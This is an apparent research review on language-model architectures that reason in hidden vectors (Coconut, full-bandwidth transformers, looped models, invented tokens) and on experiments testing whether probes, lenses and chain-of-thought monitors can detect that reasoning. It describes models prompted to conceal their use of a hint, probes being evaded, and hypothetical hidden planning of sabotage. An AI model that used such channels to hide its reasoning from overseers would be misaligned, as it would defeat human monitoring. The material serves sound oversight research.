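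The test turned out to have a flaw. On long calculations with only one variable, Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing all the steps. Division by a whole number, for instance, leaves only a few likely results, so a model can guess well from the last few lines. The researcher wrote two new versions without multiplication or division. One only swaps values between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. In both, any result remains possible until the end, so guessing from the last lines doesn't work. All the models scored lower on these versions, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

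### Fewer dependent steps than lines

Neither version measures serial depth accurately. In the twenty-line example, nine lines have no effect on the answer because later lines overwrite the values they produce. The longest chain of dependent lines among the other eleven has eight steps, which an ordinary stack of several dozen layers might be enough to compute. The number of lines in the original test therefore overstates the number of dependent steps, in this case by a factor of two and a half.

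The revised tests have different shortcuts. A model can merge a series of swaps in pairs, like the swaps in the cup game. The researcher considers the one-variable version with addition, subtraction and XOR the best test of serial calculation. Each of its lines depends on the one before, but a model could still work on all the lines at once, one binary digit at a time.

Suppose the value starts at 1 and the instructions are to add 3, XOR with 2 and add 1. The value becomes 4, then 6, then 7, which are 100, 110 and 111 in binary. The last digit changes exactly when the instruction contains an odd number, so a model can compute the last digit after every instruction by counting the odd numbers up to that point. Those digits determine where each addition carries a 1 to the next column, so the model can then compute the second-to-last digits in the same way. The number of rounds depends on how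 many binary digits the values have, and hardly on the number of instructions.

Nobody has shown that Astra uses this method, and transformers are bad at learning to count odd and even numbers over long texts. Still, a high score on this test doesn't prove that a model performed hundreds of steps in sequence.

### Does Astra's lead point to a shared cache?

Several more ordinary explanations would also account for a lead of three or four times. Astra may be deeper than Sol. At Gould and colleagues' rate of one doubling for every 1.3-fold increase in layers, Astra would need only about 1.5 to 1.7 times Sol's depth, well within what Pachocki's statement allows. The comparison is rough, because Gould and colleagues measured tasks in human working time and studied distinct layers, and repeating the same layers may help less.

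Astra may also make better use of its depth. Models use only a small part of their theoretical depth, so training alone could produce a large gain. Astra's lead over GPT-4 supports this explanation. If the two models' depths are within a factor of two, a sevenfold difference in score must come largely from something other than the number of layers. The researcher similarly concludes that the depth of the computation graph is a poor guide to how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it down, which is a safer conclusion than the existence of a shared cache.

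The order of information in a question can partly test whether a shared cache explains Astra's advantage. LatentMathBench gives the steps in the order the model needs them, so a shared cache could help at every line. Subramani's questions to Astra and Sol about Belgrade's airport mostly give the starting fact last, so the model can hardly begin until it has read nearly the whole question. A shared cache would help little there, yet Astra managed about twice as many steps as Sol, so at least part of its advantage must come from something else. Astra's lead is larger on LatentMathBench, as we would expect if it had a shared cache, but the tests differ in many other ways, and any transformer benefits from starting work early in the prompt.

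A stronger objection is that the whole calculation in LatentMathBench is in the prompt. If OpenAI's software processes prompts in parallel, as is standard, then loop 1 at one line can't use loop 6's result from the line before, even with a shared cache. The model generates only the final number, so there are almost no output tokens over which hidden depth could accumulate. For a shared cache to explain the scores, OpenAI would have to process prompts token by token, or at least in many small pieces. Outsiders could check for this, because the delay before Astra's first word would then rise steeply with the length of the prompt.

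OpenAI's public statements also count against a shared cache. Someone who replied to the researcher argued that if Astra shared its cache between loops, those statements would border on outright lies. This may be too strong, since a company could accurately describe only the depth per token. But Pachocki made his claim to reassure people worried about hidden reasoning, and giving them only the depth per token would badly mislead them if the real depth grew with the text.

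A shared cache in Astra is therefore possible but unlikely on present evidence. Better tests could reduce the uncertainty. For example, researchers could give Astra the same calculation with its lines in order and then in reverse. OpenAI could settle the question by disclosing which loop's cache entries each loop reads.

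## Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer: feeding hidden states back as input

A cache shared between loops would let deep layers pass unwritten results back to shallow ones, as a side effect of saving memory. Other designs do this deliberately by feeding the final layer's output vector, which an ordinary transformer discards after choosing a token, back into the first layer. The model can then continue a calculation through all its layers again without writing any of it down. Coconut (2024) feeds the vector back instead of writing tokens, while the full-bandwidth transformer (August 2026) does so as it writes them.

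### Replacing written steps with vectors

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After reading a question, the model switches to a latent mode, where it uses its final hidden state as the next input instead of choosing a token. It repeats this step a fixed number of times before returning to ordinary text.

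A pre-trained model has never received such vectors as input, so Hao and colleagues taught it in stages, using problems with written solutions. For a solution with three steps and one vector per step, the training examples change like this:

- Stage 0: question, step 1, step 2, step 3, answer
- Stage 1: question, vector, step 2, step 3, answer
- Stage 2: question, vector, vector, step 3, answer
- Stage 3: question, vector, vector, vector, answer

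The training loss covered only the remaining text, so each vector had to help the model predict the text that followed but didn't have to summarize the step it replaced.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 in this way on the GSM8K maths problems and on logic puzzles. In their own puzzle set, ProsQA, the model reads statements such as "every grimpus is a rorpus" and has to find a chain of them that leads to the right conclusion, avoiding dead ends. The scores are percentages:

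| Version | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Same stages, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |

On GSM8K, six vectors gave the model about two-thirds of the benefit of written reasoning. The ProsQA result looks more impressive, and Hao and colleagues attribute it to a search that keeps several paths open. They interrupted the model after one or two vectors, made it continue in words, and measured how likely it was to name each concept. In one puzzle, the probability after the first vector was spread over several branches, with "lempus" highest at 33%. After the second, the model gave 87% to "rorpus", which is on a different branch.

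However, the version with pause tokens did almost as well on ProsQA, and pause tokens carry nothing back to the first layer. The staged training therefore explains nearly all of the gain there. The maths results are better evidence that the vectors matter, because replacing the vectors with pause tokens lowered the score by ten points.

### Whether the vectors do the reasoning

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answers depend on Coconut's vectors. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each using five vectors, and had them answer each question with the reasoning from a different one. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 19 to 50 points when the reasoning was written, but by at most 3.4 points when it was in Coconut's vectors. They conclude that the vectors are placeholders.

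They also altered the reasoning directly to make models stop treating harmful requests as harmful. In Llama 3 8B, altering the written text worked in 50% of cases, while altering the vectors worked in 5%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were about 12% and 10%.

These models may not have needed their vectors. Zhang and colleagues trained them on a logic task that even GPT-2 solves 94% of the time without reasoning, and MMLU mostly tests knowledge. The experiments show that Coconut's training doesn't reliably put reasoning into the vectors, but they don't show that vectors can't hold it. A later method, CODI, gives the vectors more guidance. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), it trains a model's hidden states to match those of a teacher that reasons in text.

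### A second channel beside the text

The full-bandwidth transformer picks a token at every step, like any other language model. But Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, also keep the top-layer vector and combine it with that token to form the next input:

next input = (W₁h) × σ(W₂e)

Here h is the top-layer vector from the previous step, e is the vector for the chosen token, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and × multiplies the two vectors number by number. The token therefore controls how much of each number in W₁h reaches the next input. For example, if W₁h is (4, −2, 6) and the factor computed from the token is (0.5, 1, 0), the next input is (2, −2, 0).

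In the model that Wang and colleagues tested, h consists of 1,536 numbers. At 16 bits each, h takes up 24,576 bits, while the token carries at most 17 bits.

With feedback, the transformer in the laptop example would no longer run out of layers for developing its plan. The top layer's hidden state re-enters at layer 1 with the next token, so the model can keep working on the plan while it writes about battery life. Coconut's silent steps at least leave a gap in the text where a reader would expect reasoning, but the full-bandwidth transformer can write a complete, fluent chain of thought while the reasoning that matters passes through the hidden states.

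Wang and colleagues confirmed that feedback carries information about earlier text to the model's first layer. They gave the model texts that set a value to zero or one, continued with irrelevant operations, and ended in a colon. Without feedback, the first layer's input at the colon represents only the colon, so a linear probe on that input did no better than chance at recovering the value. With feedback from the previous token, the probe recovered the value every time. They caution that the model may not use everything a probe can find.

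### Training without going token by token

Training on this feedback directly would mean processing one token after another, as with other nonlinear recurrences. Wang and colleagues instead run the whole text through the model several times, with all tokens in parallel:

- Pass 1 is an ordinary forward pass.
- Pass 2 gives each token the top-layer vector that pass 1 produced at the token before it.
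- Pass 3 does the same with the vectors from pass 2.

Each extra pass carries information one token further through the feedback channel. The model makes only the ordinary pass for the first 75% of training, so a developer could start from a partly trained standard transformer.

In a run on 200 billion tokens, models trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. Using three passes in 3% of the training batches fixed this, and the model stayed stable for 1,000 passes. The same recipe failed at 400 billion tokens, where Wang and colleagues had to use three passes throughout the last quarter of training. They can't fully explain why three passes are enough.

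### What the feedback buys

All the models had about a billion parameters. These are the scores after instruction tuning, in percent, for the 400-billion-token model with the stable recipe. MATH-500 is another mathematics test, while HumanEval and MBPP test programming:

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
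|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

Feedback improved every score by one to four points compared with running the same weights without it. A second pass over the prompt raised the GSM8K score further, to 73.1%.

Generation was only 2.3% slower. Training slowed down more, because a step with three passes took 1.13 seconds, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary step. Over the whole run, the extra passes raised the training computation to the equivalent of 600 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues summarize the benefit as roughly that of training on 1.5 times as many tokens, so the method gains about as much as ordinary training would with the same compute. It makes more sense for a developer who is short of good text, or who wants a better model that runs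 almost as fast.

If the model were doing more of its reasoning in the hidden channel, its written solutions should get shorter, but there is only slight evidence of this. Before instruction tuning, the median solution fell from 486 tokens to 467 on MATH-500 but grew from 96 to 108 on HumanEval. The shortening was weaker after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the example solutions, which came from ordinary models, taught the model to write everything out again.

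### From 4,920 steps to 4.9 million

By Redwood Research's measure, every unreadable step adds the depth of another forward pass. At 4,920 per pass, as in the earlier 60-layer example, a thousand steps of feedback give

1,000 × 4,920 = 4,920,000

or almost 300 times the ceiling of 17,000 for open models that reason in text. The token written at each step doesn't reduce this number, because the path through the vectors goes around it.

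Wang and colleagues write that feedback adds no asymptotic depth during generation. They are counting total depth, including the path through written tokens, which is just as long in an ordinary transformer. They agree with Redwood Research about the depth that doesn't pass through written tokens, and they warn that their design makes CoT monitoring harder.

The 4.9 million is an upper bound, and their own data suggest that the trained models used far less. In one experiment, they rebuilt the KV cache of four finished solutions, averaging 420 tokens, from the text alone. Three parallel passes reproduced it with an error of about 1.2%, and the model's preferred next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Even with the recorded hidden states, the error was about 1%, because of rounding differences between the two ways of running the model. Computation that appeared to need 420 dependent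 passes could therefore be done in about three. If the 60-layer model behaved the same way, its effective depth would be about 14,760, within the range of today's open models.

That reassurance applies to models trained with at most three passes, which had little chance to learn long hidden calculations. Training that rewarded correct answers to long problems might teach models to do them. Three passes would then no longer be enough to rebuild the cache, so a developer could try rebuilding the cache in three passes as a rough check on how much hidden serial work a model does.

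### Training through the hidden state

Feeding hidden states back as input also changes how training shapes what passes between steps. Training adjusts a network using gradients, which indicate how a small change in each number would affect the error. In an ordinary chain of thought, gradients can't pass back through the choice of a token. Reinforcement learning can still make a token more or less likely, but it searches mainly among texts that a model trained on human writing would produce anyway.

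A vector allows much finer adjustment. When the model makes a mistake at token 150, the gradient can flow back to the vector passed on at token 149 and show how to improve each of its 1,536 numbers slightly. Most of these changes correspond to no change in wording. Over many training steps, they can add up to a code that works well for the next pass but that people can't read, even though nobody intended to hide anything. This is why Redwood Research does not count a node as readable if gradients have passed through it.

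Coconut's training never directly scores the vectors it feeds back as input, so nothing in the training keeps them readable. They can still start out partly readable. When Hao and colleagues translated the first vector in a maths problem into words, it often matched an intermediate result.

The full-bandwidth transformer is a milder case than Coconut. Its top-layer vectors still have to predict the next token, which ties them to language, and Redwood Research accepts that its written tokens would remain rooted in natural language. But many different vectors predict the same word, so training can make the vectors carry other information too. When Wang and colleagues blocked the gradient between passes, feedback still helped, but much less, so a developer who blocked it to preserve oversight would lose much of the benefit.

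### Reasoning in invented tokens

Even a narrow channel can be unreadable. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, added 64 meaningless tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained it to reason in sequences of at most 128 of them. Each token carries six bits, so a whole sequence holds at most 768 bits, about a thirtieth of what one vector in the full-bandwidth transformer holds.

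To make the invented tokens useful, they first trained the model on sequences containing a question, a written solution, a string of invented tokens, and the answer, while preventing the answer from attending to the written solution. Anything useful in the solution had to reach the answer through the hidden states at the invented tokens. They then trained the model to produce such strings from the question alone and refined the strings with reinforcement learning.

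With Qwen3-8B, this method scored 90.8% on MATH-500 using an average of 144 tokens, including the answer. A comparably trained model that wrote out its reasoning scored 92.6% using 1,671 tokens. Shuffling the invented tokens lowered the score by about eight points, so their order carries information. Redwood Research counts these tokens as unreadable because pre-training gave them no meaning. In the 60-layer model, 128 of them would give a depth of about 630,000.

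The method is more limited on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, the model scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% for written reasoning, but it produced 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of these could be invented tokens, so the model wrote more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text, which presumably included much of its reasoning.

### How close these designs are to use

Coconut is not close to practical use. Training requires a separate forward pass for each vector, run one after another, and depends on written solutions. The method also did worse than written chain of thought on mathematics. Invented tokens are closer to practical use because a developer can add them to a finished model and avoid most of the computation needed to generate reasoning on easier problems.

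Designs that feed hidden states back alongside the text are developing fastest. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, list seven other feedback designs from 2026, including one from ByteDance. They found that feeding back a layer somewhat below the top gave better predictions than feeding back the top layer. Their design lets every part of every layer read the previous token's results from its own level and above. It beat the full-bandwidth transformer at all three sizes tested, in mixture-of-experts models with up to 4 billion parameters. It raised the largest model's average score on seventeen benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0%, for about 1.1% more computation per generated token. The design would be harder to inspect, because information returns through many layers instead of one vector.

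These gains are real but small, and Kimi K3 has 700 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. The bigger unknown is reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach long reasoning. It often requires recalculating how likely the current model is to write a solution that an earlier version wrote. With feedback, calculating this exactly requires replaying the solution token by token. Wang and colleagues suggest two shortcuts but have not tried either in reinforcement learning. One approximates the replay with a few parallel passes and can carry gradients across a few tokens. The other reuses the vectors recorded when the solution was written and treats them as fixed, so gradients from later tokens would not change how the model produces them.

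## Experiments on monitoring reasoning that is not written down

When a model reasons in hidden vectors, anyone with full access to the model can record the vectors, but interpreting them is hard. Researchers can often detect a specific thing they were looking for, such as whether a model followed a hint. They can sometimes recover intermediate results from small models doing school arithmetic. None of the experiments below recovered a connected line of reasoning that the researchers didn't already expect to find.

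### Probes and the logit lens

Probes, the small classifiers that researchers used on the Sokoban network, take as input a model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w·h + b

With weights w = (1, −2), b = 0 and activations h = (3, 1), the probe's score is 3 − 2 = 1, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 73%. Training a probe requires labelled examples, such as activations from honest and from deceptive answers, and the probe detects only the property that was labelled.

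The logit lens needs no labels. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it receives. At the top, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix W, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same to a vector from a lower layer:

scores = rescale(h) × W

The logit lens gives the highest scores to the words the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. It fails when middle layers represent information differently from the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens extracts little from several families of models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. The tuned lens first converts each layer's vector with a learned linear map, trained so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final one.

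### Detecting reliance on a hint

The most direct comparison of written and hidden reasoning is *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026). The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, either to answer immediately or to write out their reasoning first. Two other versions reasoned in vectors, as Coconut does. One used CODI, whose teacher reasons in text, and the other used SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder trained to reconstruct one written step from each vector.

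The prompts contained a hint, such as a user saying "I think the answer is 1020". A model was counted as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The hints were always correct, because a model that repeats a wrong hint has almost certainly copied it, and a monitor could detect this from the answer alone. Some of the models got worse at maths when they saw a hint, so Ferreira and colleagues trained all of them further to use hints.

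They scored monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random case of reliance above a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. They tested each monitor on the kind of data it was trained on and then on a new dataset for the same type of task. The table shows these two scores in that order, separated by an arrow. The first score is the second plus the reported drop, so it may be off by 0.01.

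| Model | Monitor's input | Maths | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer only | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| CODI | Words from the logit lens | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer only | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.62 |
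| SIM-CoT | Words from the logit lens | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.53 |
| No reasoning | Activations | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |

On maths questions, monitors did almost as well with hidden reasoning as with written reasoning. On common-sense questions, written reasoning helped so little that a probe on CODI beat a monitor reading another model's full text. But the probes on CODI and SIM-CoT lost much of their accuracy on new questions, where the SIM-CoT probe did little better than guessing.

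In written maths, contradictions often reveal that a model relied on a hint. When the written-reasoning model relied on a hint, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On common-sense questions, by contrast, a model can easily write a plausible argument for any answer. Ferreira and colleagues confirmed that contradictions matter by swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions wherever the model had relied on the hint, which raised the text monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82.

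SIM-CoT's decoder did no better than the logit lens, though it should have made SIM-CoT's vectors more readable. On common-sense questions, the decoder collapsed into repeating a pattern that began with "People".

These results offer only limited reassurance about hidden reasoning, because the probe worked just as well on the model that did no reasoning. It read the activations at the answer, where the effects of the hint were still visible, so it didn't have to follow any steps before it. Copying a hint also takes very little computation. A model that plans sabotage over thousands of hidden steps would pose a different problem, and nobody would have labelled examples of it to train a probe on.

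### Perfect scores for the wrong reason

A probe can score perfectly without detecting any reasoning. In *When Depth Adds Nothing* (Fatima, 2026), a looped transformer with 2.3 million parameters learned a task through reinforcement learning, and the task's input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes trained at every loop all had an AUROC of 1.0, but these scores alone don't show that the exploit is visible throughout the model's hidden computation.

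Fatima then trained the same kind of probe on the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and on the input vectors alone. Those probes also scored 1.0, although the earlier model had not yet been trained on the task and the input vectors had not passed through a single loop. A single bit recording whether the input contained the leak scored 0.99. A probe could therefore score this well by detecting the leak, without detecting any of the model's reasoning.

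The model was very small and the leak was easy to see, so probes may still add something on other looped models. But a probe's high score is uninformative without a simpler method's score for comparison. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives another example. Its probes could predict from a looped model's hidden states whether the coming answer would be right. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the model's confidence in its tokens, combined with simple facts about the question, predicted this equally well. Adding the hidden states improved the prediction by about 0.05, too little for the test to rule out chance.

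The experiment with hints partly passes this check. Every monitored prompt contained a hint, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting one. In maths, CODI's answer alone gave a score of 0.81, so the activations added 0.09. On common-sense questions, they added 0.13 for CODI and nothing for SIM-CoT.

Even information that the model itself computes may play no part in its decision. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models encode properties a probe can recover even when the task doesn't require them. In the Sokoban studies, for example, a probe predicted the player's steps well, but edits based on it rarely changed those steps.

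Interventions are therefore better evidence. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) studied models that use hidden vectors to search for a path through a graph. The researchers changed a connection at a chosen depth of the graph, ran the model on the original and changed graphs, and transplanted one hidden state from one run to the other. If the answer changes to match the run the state came from, that state carried something the model used. The results showed a clear pattern of step-by-step search in one model design and a weaker pattern in another. Both designs reasoned in vectors on the same task, so an interpretation that holds for one hidden-reasoning model may not hold for another.

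Researchers who claim that a probe has read a model's reasoning should show that it outperforms the same probe applied to the input and to a model that hasn't learned the behaviour. They should also show that changing what the probe found changes what the model does.

### What Huginn's loops reveal

Huginn, the looped model with a four-layer recurrent block, suits the logit lens because the model could turn the state at the end of every loop into an answer. Researchers have disagreed about what the lens shows in these states.

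In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and made it answer immediately. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by its score after each of 16 loops. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent in early loops and the answer, 7, in later ones. On the 67 suitable problems that Huginn got right, the intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the answer generally ranked higher. The order briefly reversed around the sixth loop in most cases, which might mean that the model was rechecking the answer. Lu and colleagues found no clear sign of stepwise reasoning, though they say their tools might have missed it.

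The decoded output depended heavily on the tool. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens produced words like "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens, which uses Huginn's own two closing layers, gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 for the same vector. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words like "clarification". A monitor with only one of these tools could easily mistake a readable state for noise.

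There may also have been little reasoning to find. Without written working, Huginn's score on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and going beyond 32 loops didn't help. With written working, it scored 24.9%, or 38.1% with more lenient marking.

Cui and Ye (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about the same model in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. They gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions and decoded its probabilities for the four options after each of 30 loops. When asked what starfish are classified as, it first spread its probability across the options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to the right answer, "echinoderm". It made a sustained switch of this kind in 32% of cases. Its probabilities took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when those options were absurd.

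The readout shows only which option the model ranks highest at each loop. Cui and Ye call looped models "uniquely transparent" because anyone can watch this answer change. The readout doesn't show why Huginn dropped "fish", or whether any reasoning led to the switch. Only 52% of the switches ended on the correct answer. Accuracy was higher on the questions where Huginn switched, but this doesn't prove that switching improved it. The findings are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, since a model's top-ranked answer can be visible at every loop while the steps that produced it are not.

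Other looped models show less change between loops for a monitor to observe. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, decoded every loop of eight models from four families. In six of them, 76–89% of the tokens in an answer had settled on their final choice after the first loop. Only Huginn settled gradually, with 33% of tokens settled after the first loop and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. In every model, the pattern was almost the same on harder maths problems.

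The later loops still have an effect. In all six of the Ouro and Parcae-type models and their relatives that settle early, 73–88% of the total change in the probabilities came after the top choice was fixed. Later loops may also store information in the cache for use at later tokens, which a readout of the next word could miss.

The Jacobian lens, a more elaborate tool, doesn't remove the difficulty. It estimates how a small change in one state would affect a later one. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), each lens works on Huginn only for the one or two loops before the loop it was fitted to. When Huginn was given a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, a series of lenses detected "Tokyo" from loop 2 or 3 through loop 16, the last loop. Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, instead lost the corresponding information at the end of each loop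 and recomputed it in the next.

### Whether more loops make the text less informative

In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (October 2026) tested whether extra unwritten computation makes a looped model's chain of thought less useful to overseers. They ran two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, at their usual four loops and also at six and eight.

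In five of the eight tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer as a user's guess. In the other three, it contained a condition that should affect the answer. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, read the chain of thought and judged whether it acknowledged using this cue. The score compares how often the monitor noticed the cue with how often the cue must have mattered:

score = share of correct answers flagged ÷ share of correct answers due to the cue (at most 1)

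Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the cue and 40% without it. The cue then accounts for half of the correct answers. If the monitor flags 30% of all the correct answers, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

When the smaller model was prompted to conceal its use of the cue, going from four loops to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The score did not consistently decline on the other five tasks. In one logic puzzle, the chain of thought mentioned the user's guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six loops and never with eight, although the final answer was the same.

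Wang and colleagues checked whether changes in chain-of-thought length or accuracy could explain the results. The chains of thought didn't get shorter overall, average accuracy stayed about the same, and neither change correlated significantly with the change in score across tasks. However, Ouro was trained with four loops, so eight is unfamiliar. Olszowiec and colleagues found that the base versions of Ouro predict text best after three or four loops and worse with more. This mismatch, or a greater ability to follow the instruction to conceal, could explain the results without any increase in hidden reasoning.

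The researchers also compared the two-loop model Nanbeige4.2-3B with six non-looping models. Under the same instruction to conceal, Nanbeige scored 78.8% on average and the others between 66.2% and 79.3%. Because the models differ in training and ability, this is weak evidence that looping is harmless, though better evidence that two loops aren't enough to ruin a chain of thought. Like the Llama experiment, the comparison tests whether a model *acknowledges* a cue that takes little computation to use, not whether it can move long reasoning out of the text.

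### Which tools work on Mamba

Most interpretability tools were built for transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried several of these tools on Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent language models, using models with up to 7 billion parameters.

The tuned lens worked on both, and its predictions improved from layer to layer as they do in transformers. The plain logit lens did poorly in Mamba's early layers. Mamba uses the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so an early vector decodes mostly to the current input token. This problem is specific to these models and isn't caused by recurrence.

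Probes for the truth also carried over to Mamba. Paulo and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob", and trained probes on prompts with "Alice", where it answered correctly. On "Bob" prompts, the probes still tended to pick out the correct answer, with an AUROC above 0.7 on hard questions. Since the model's output on those prompts was wrong, the probes can't simply have been reading the answer it was about to give.

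Steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely, worked less evenly. The researchers computed the vector from the average difference between examples with and without the behaviour. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer, and had almost no effect on flattery or refusals in either model.

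Steering also worked on the recurrent state itself. Paulo and colleagues added a vector for "use French" to RWKV's state once, at the end of an English request for a story about dogs, and the model wrote the story in French. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every token, but one edit was enough here because the state carries information forward. For the same reason, the state is a natural place to look for a stored intention.

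But the probes and lenses in that work read the vectors passing between layers, not the recurrent state. Brauer and colleagues could transplant a transformer's cache entries for chosen filler dots, but a Mamba state blends all earlier tokens together, so it has no separate entries to copy. To read a delta-rule state such as Kimi K3's, an overseer would need the right keys and may not know which ones matter. K3 is also 400 times as large as the biggest model in these tests.

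### A word from each step or a written argument

The best results in translating hidden reasoning steps into words come from models that learned to imitate written solutions. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied versions of GPT-2 trained with Coconut and CODI that used six hidden vectors. They first cut the reasoning short and had the models answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models often gave the same answer without using any of the vectors, so the vectors contained no reasoning worth decoding.

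In maths problems, the vectors mattered more. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded them into words and searched for the results of a known correct solution. For example, if Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, the working for her total time is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a correct solution in 71–93% of the problems the models got right, but in only 24–36% of those the models got wrong.

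That gap seriously limits the method's usefulness for oversight, because the method works less well when the model does something the researchers don't expect, which is when an overseer most needs it.

Arithmetic is also unusually easy to interpret from decoded words, because a reader who sees 30, 40 and 70 can work out how they are connected. If the decoded words were "backup", "delete" and "Friday", the model might be planning to delete a backup on Friday or planning not to, and a reader would need a full sentence to tell which. Decoding only the most likely word also discards most of a vector with thousands of numbers, whereas a written argument states how its parts are related and can reveal something that nobody thought to look for.

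OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* tested larger models and found that monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Written reasoning can also mislead, as it did on the common-sense questions, so probes are useful as additional evidence when a model gives plausible reasons for an answer it copied.

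Probes are a poor substitute for written reasoning if developers train models against the probes. Ferreira and colleagues point to earlier work in which models learned to evade probes on their activations. Overseers can compare a probe's output with a model's written reasoning, but if the model reasons only in vectors, they have only its actions and answers to compare.

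## Proposals for reporting and limiting unwritten reasoning

Hidden vectors are hard to read, so several groups want to track how much reasoning models can do in them, and some want to limit it. The reports about Astra's architecture made the question urgent. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as saying that the reports, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". About a week after Astra's release, Greenblatt and two colleagues published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (Redwood Research, 2026).

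### What companies would disclose

The proposal asks AI companies to do three things:

- Report how much unwritten reasoning or communication their architectures could allow, with outside verification.
- Share their evidence about monitorability and let outside experts check it.
- Publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more unwritten reasoning.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that are never released. Otherwise a company could scale up a deeply recurrent prototype before anyone outside knew about it. Redwood Research also points out that a company can drop a hard-to-monitor design more easily early in its research than later.

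Outside evaluators could interview employees without needing to see the architecture, and employees would have a way to tell them if the company's account was false. This would protect trade secrets, but it would be weaker than an inspection because it would rely on well-informed employees speaking up.

The outside experts would see the company's unredacted results and run their own experiments. In the stress tests, they would check whether a model can pursue a forbidden side task during ordinary work without a monitor detecting it, first when the model is prompted to hide the task and then after it is trained to do so. The reviews might take place every six months and whenever a new design made a model much deeper.

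A company would explain in its policy which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would persuade it that one of them is still easy to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly how much of its research computing and staff it devotes to these architectures.

### Depth as a multiple of an open model

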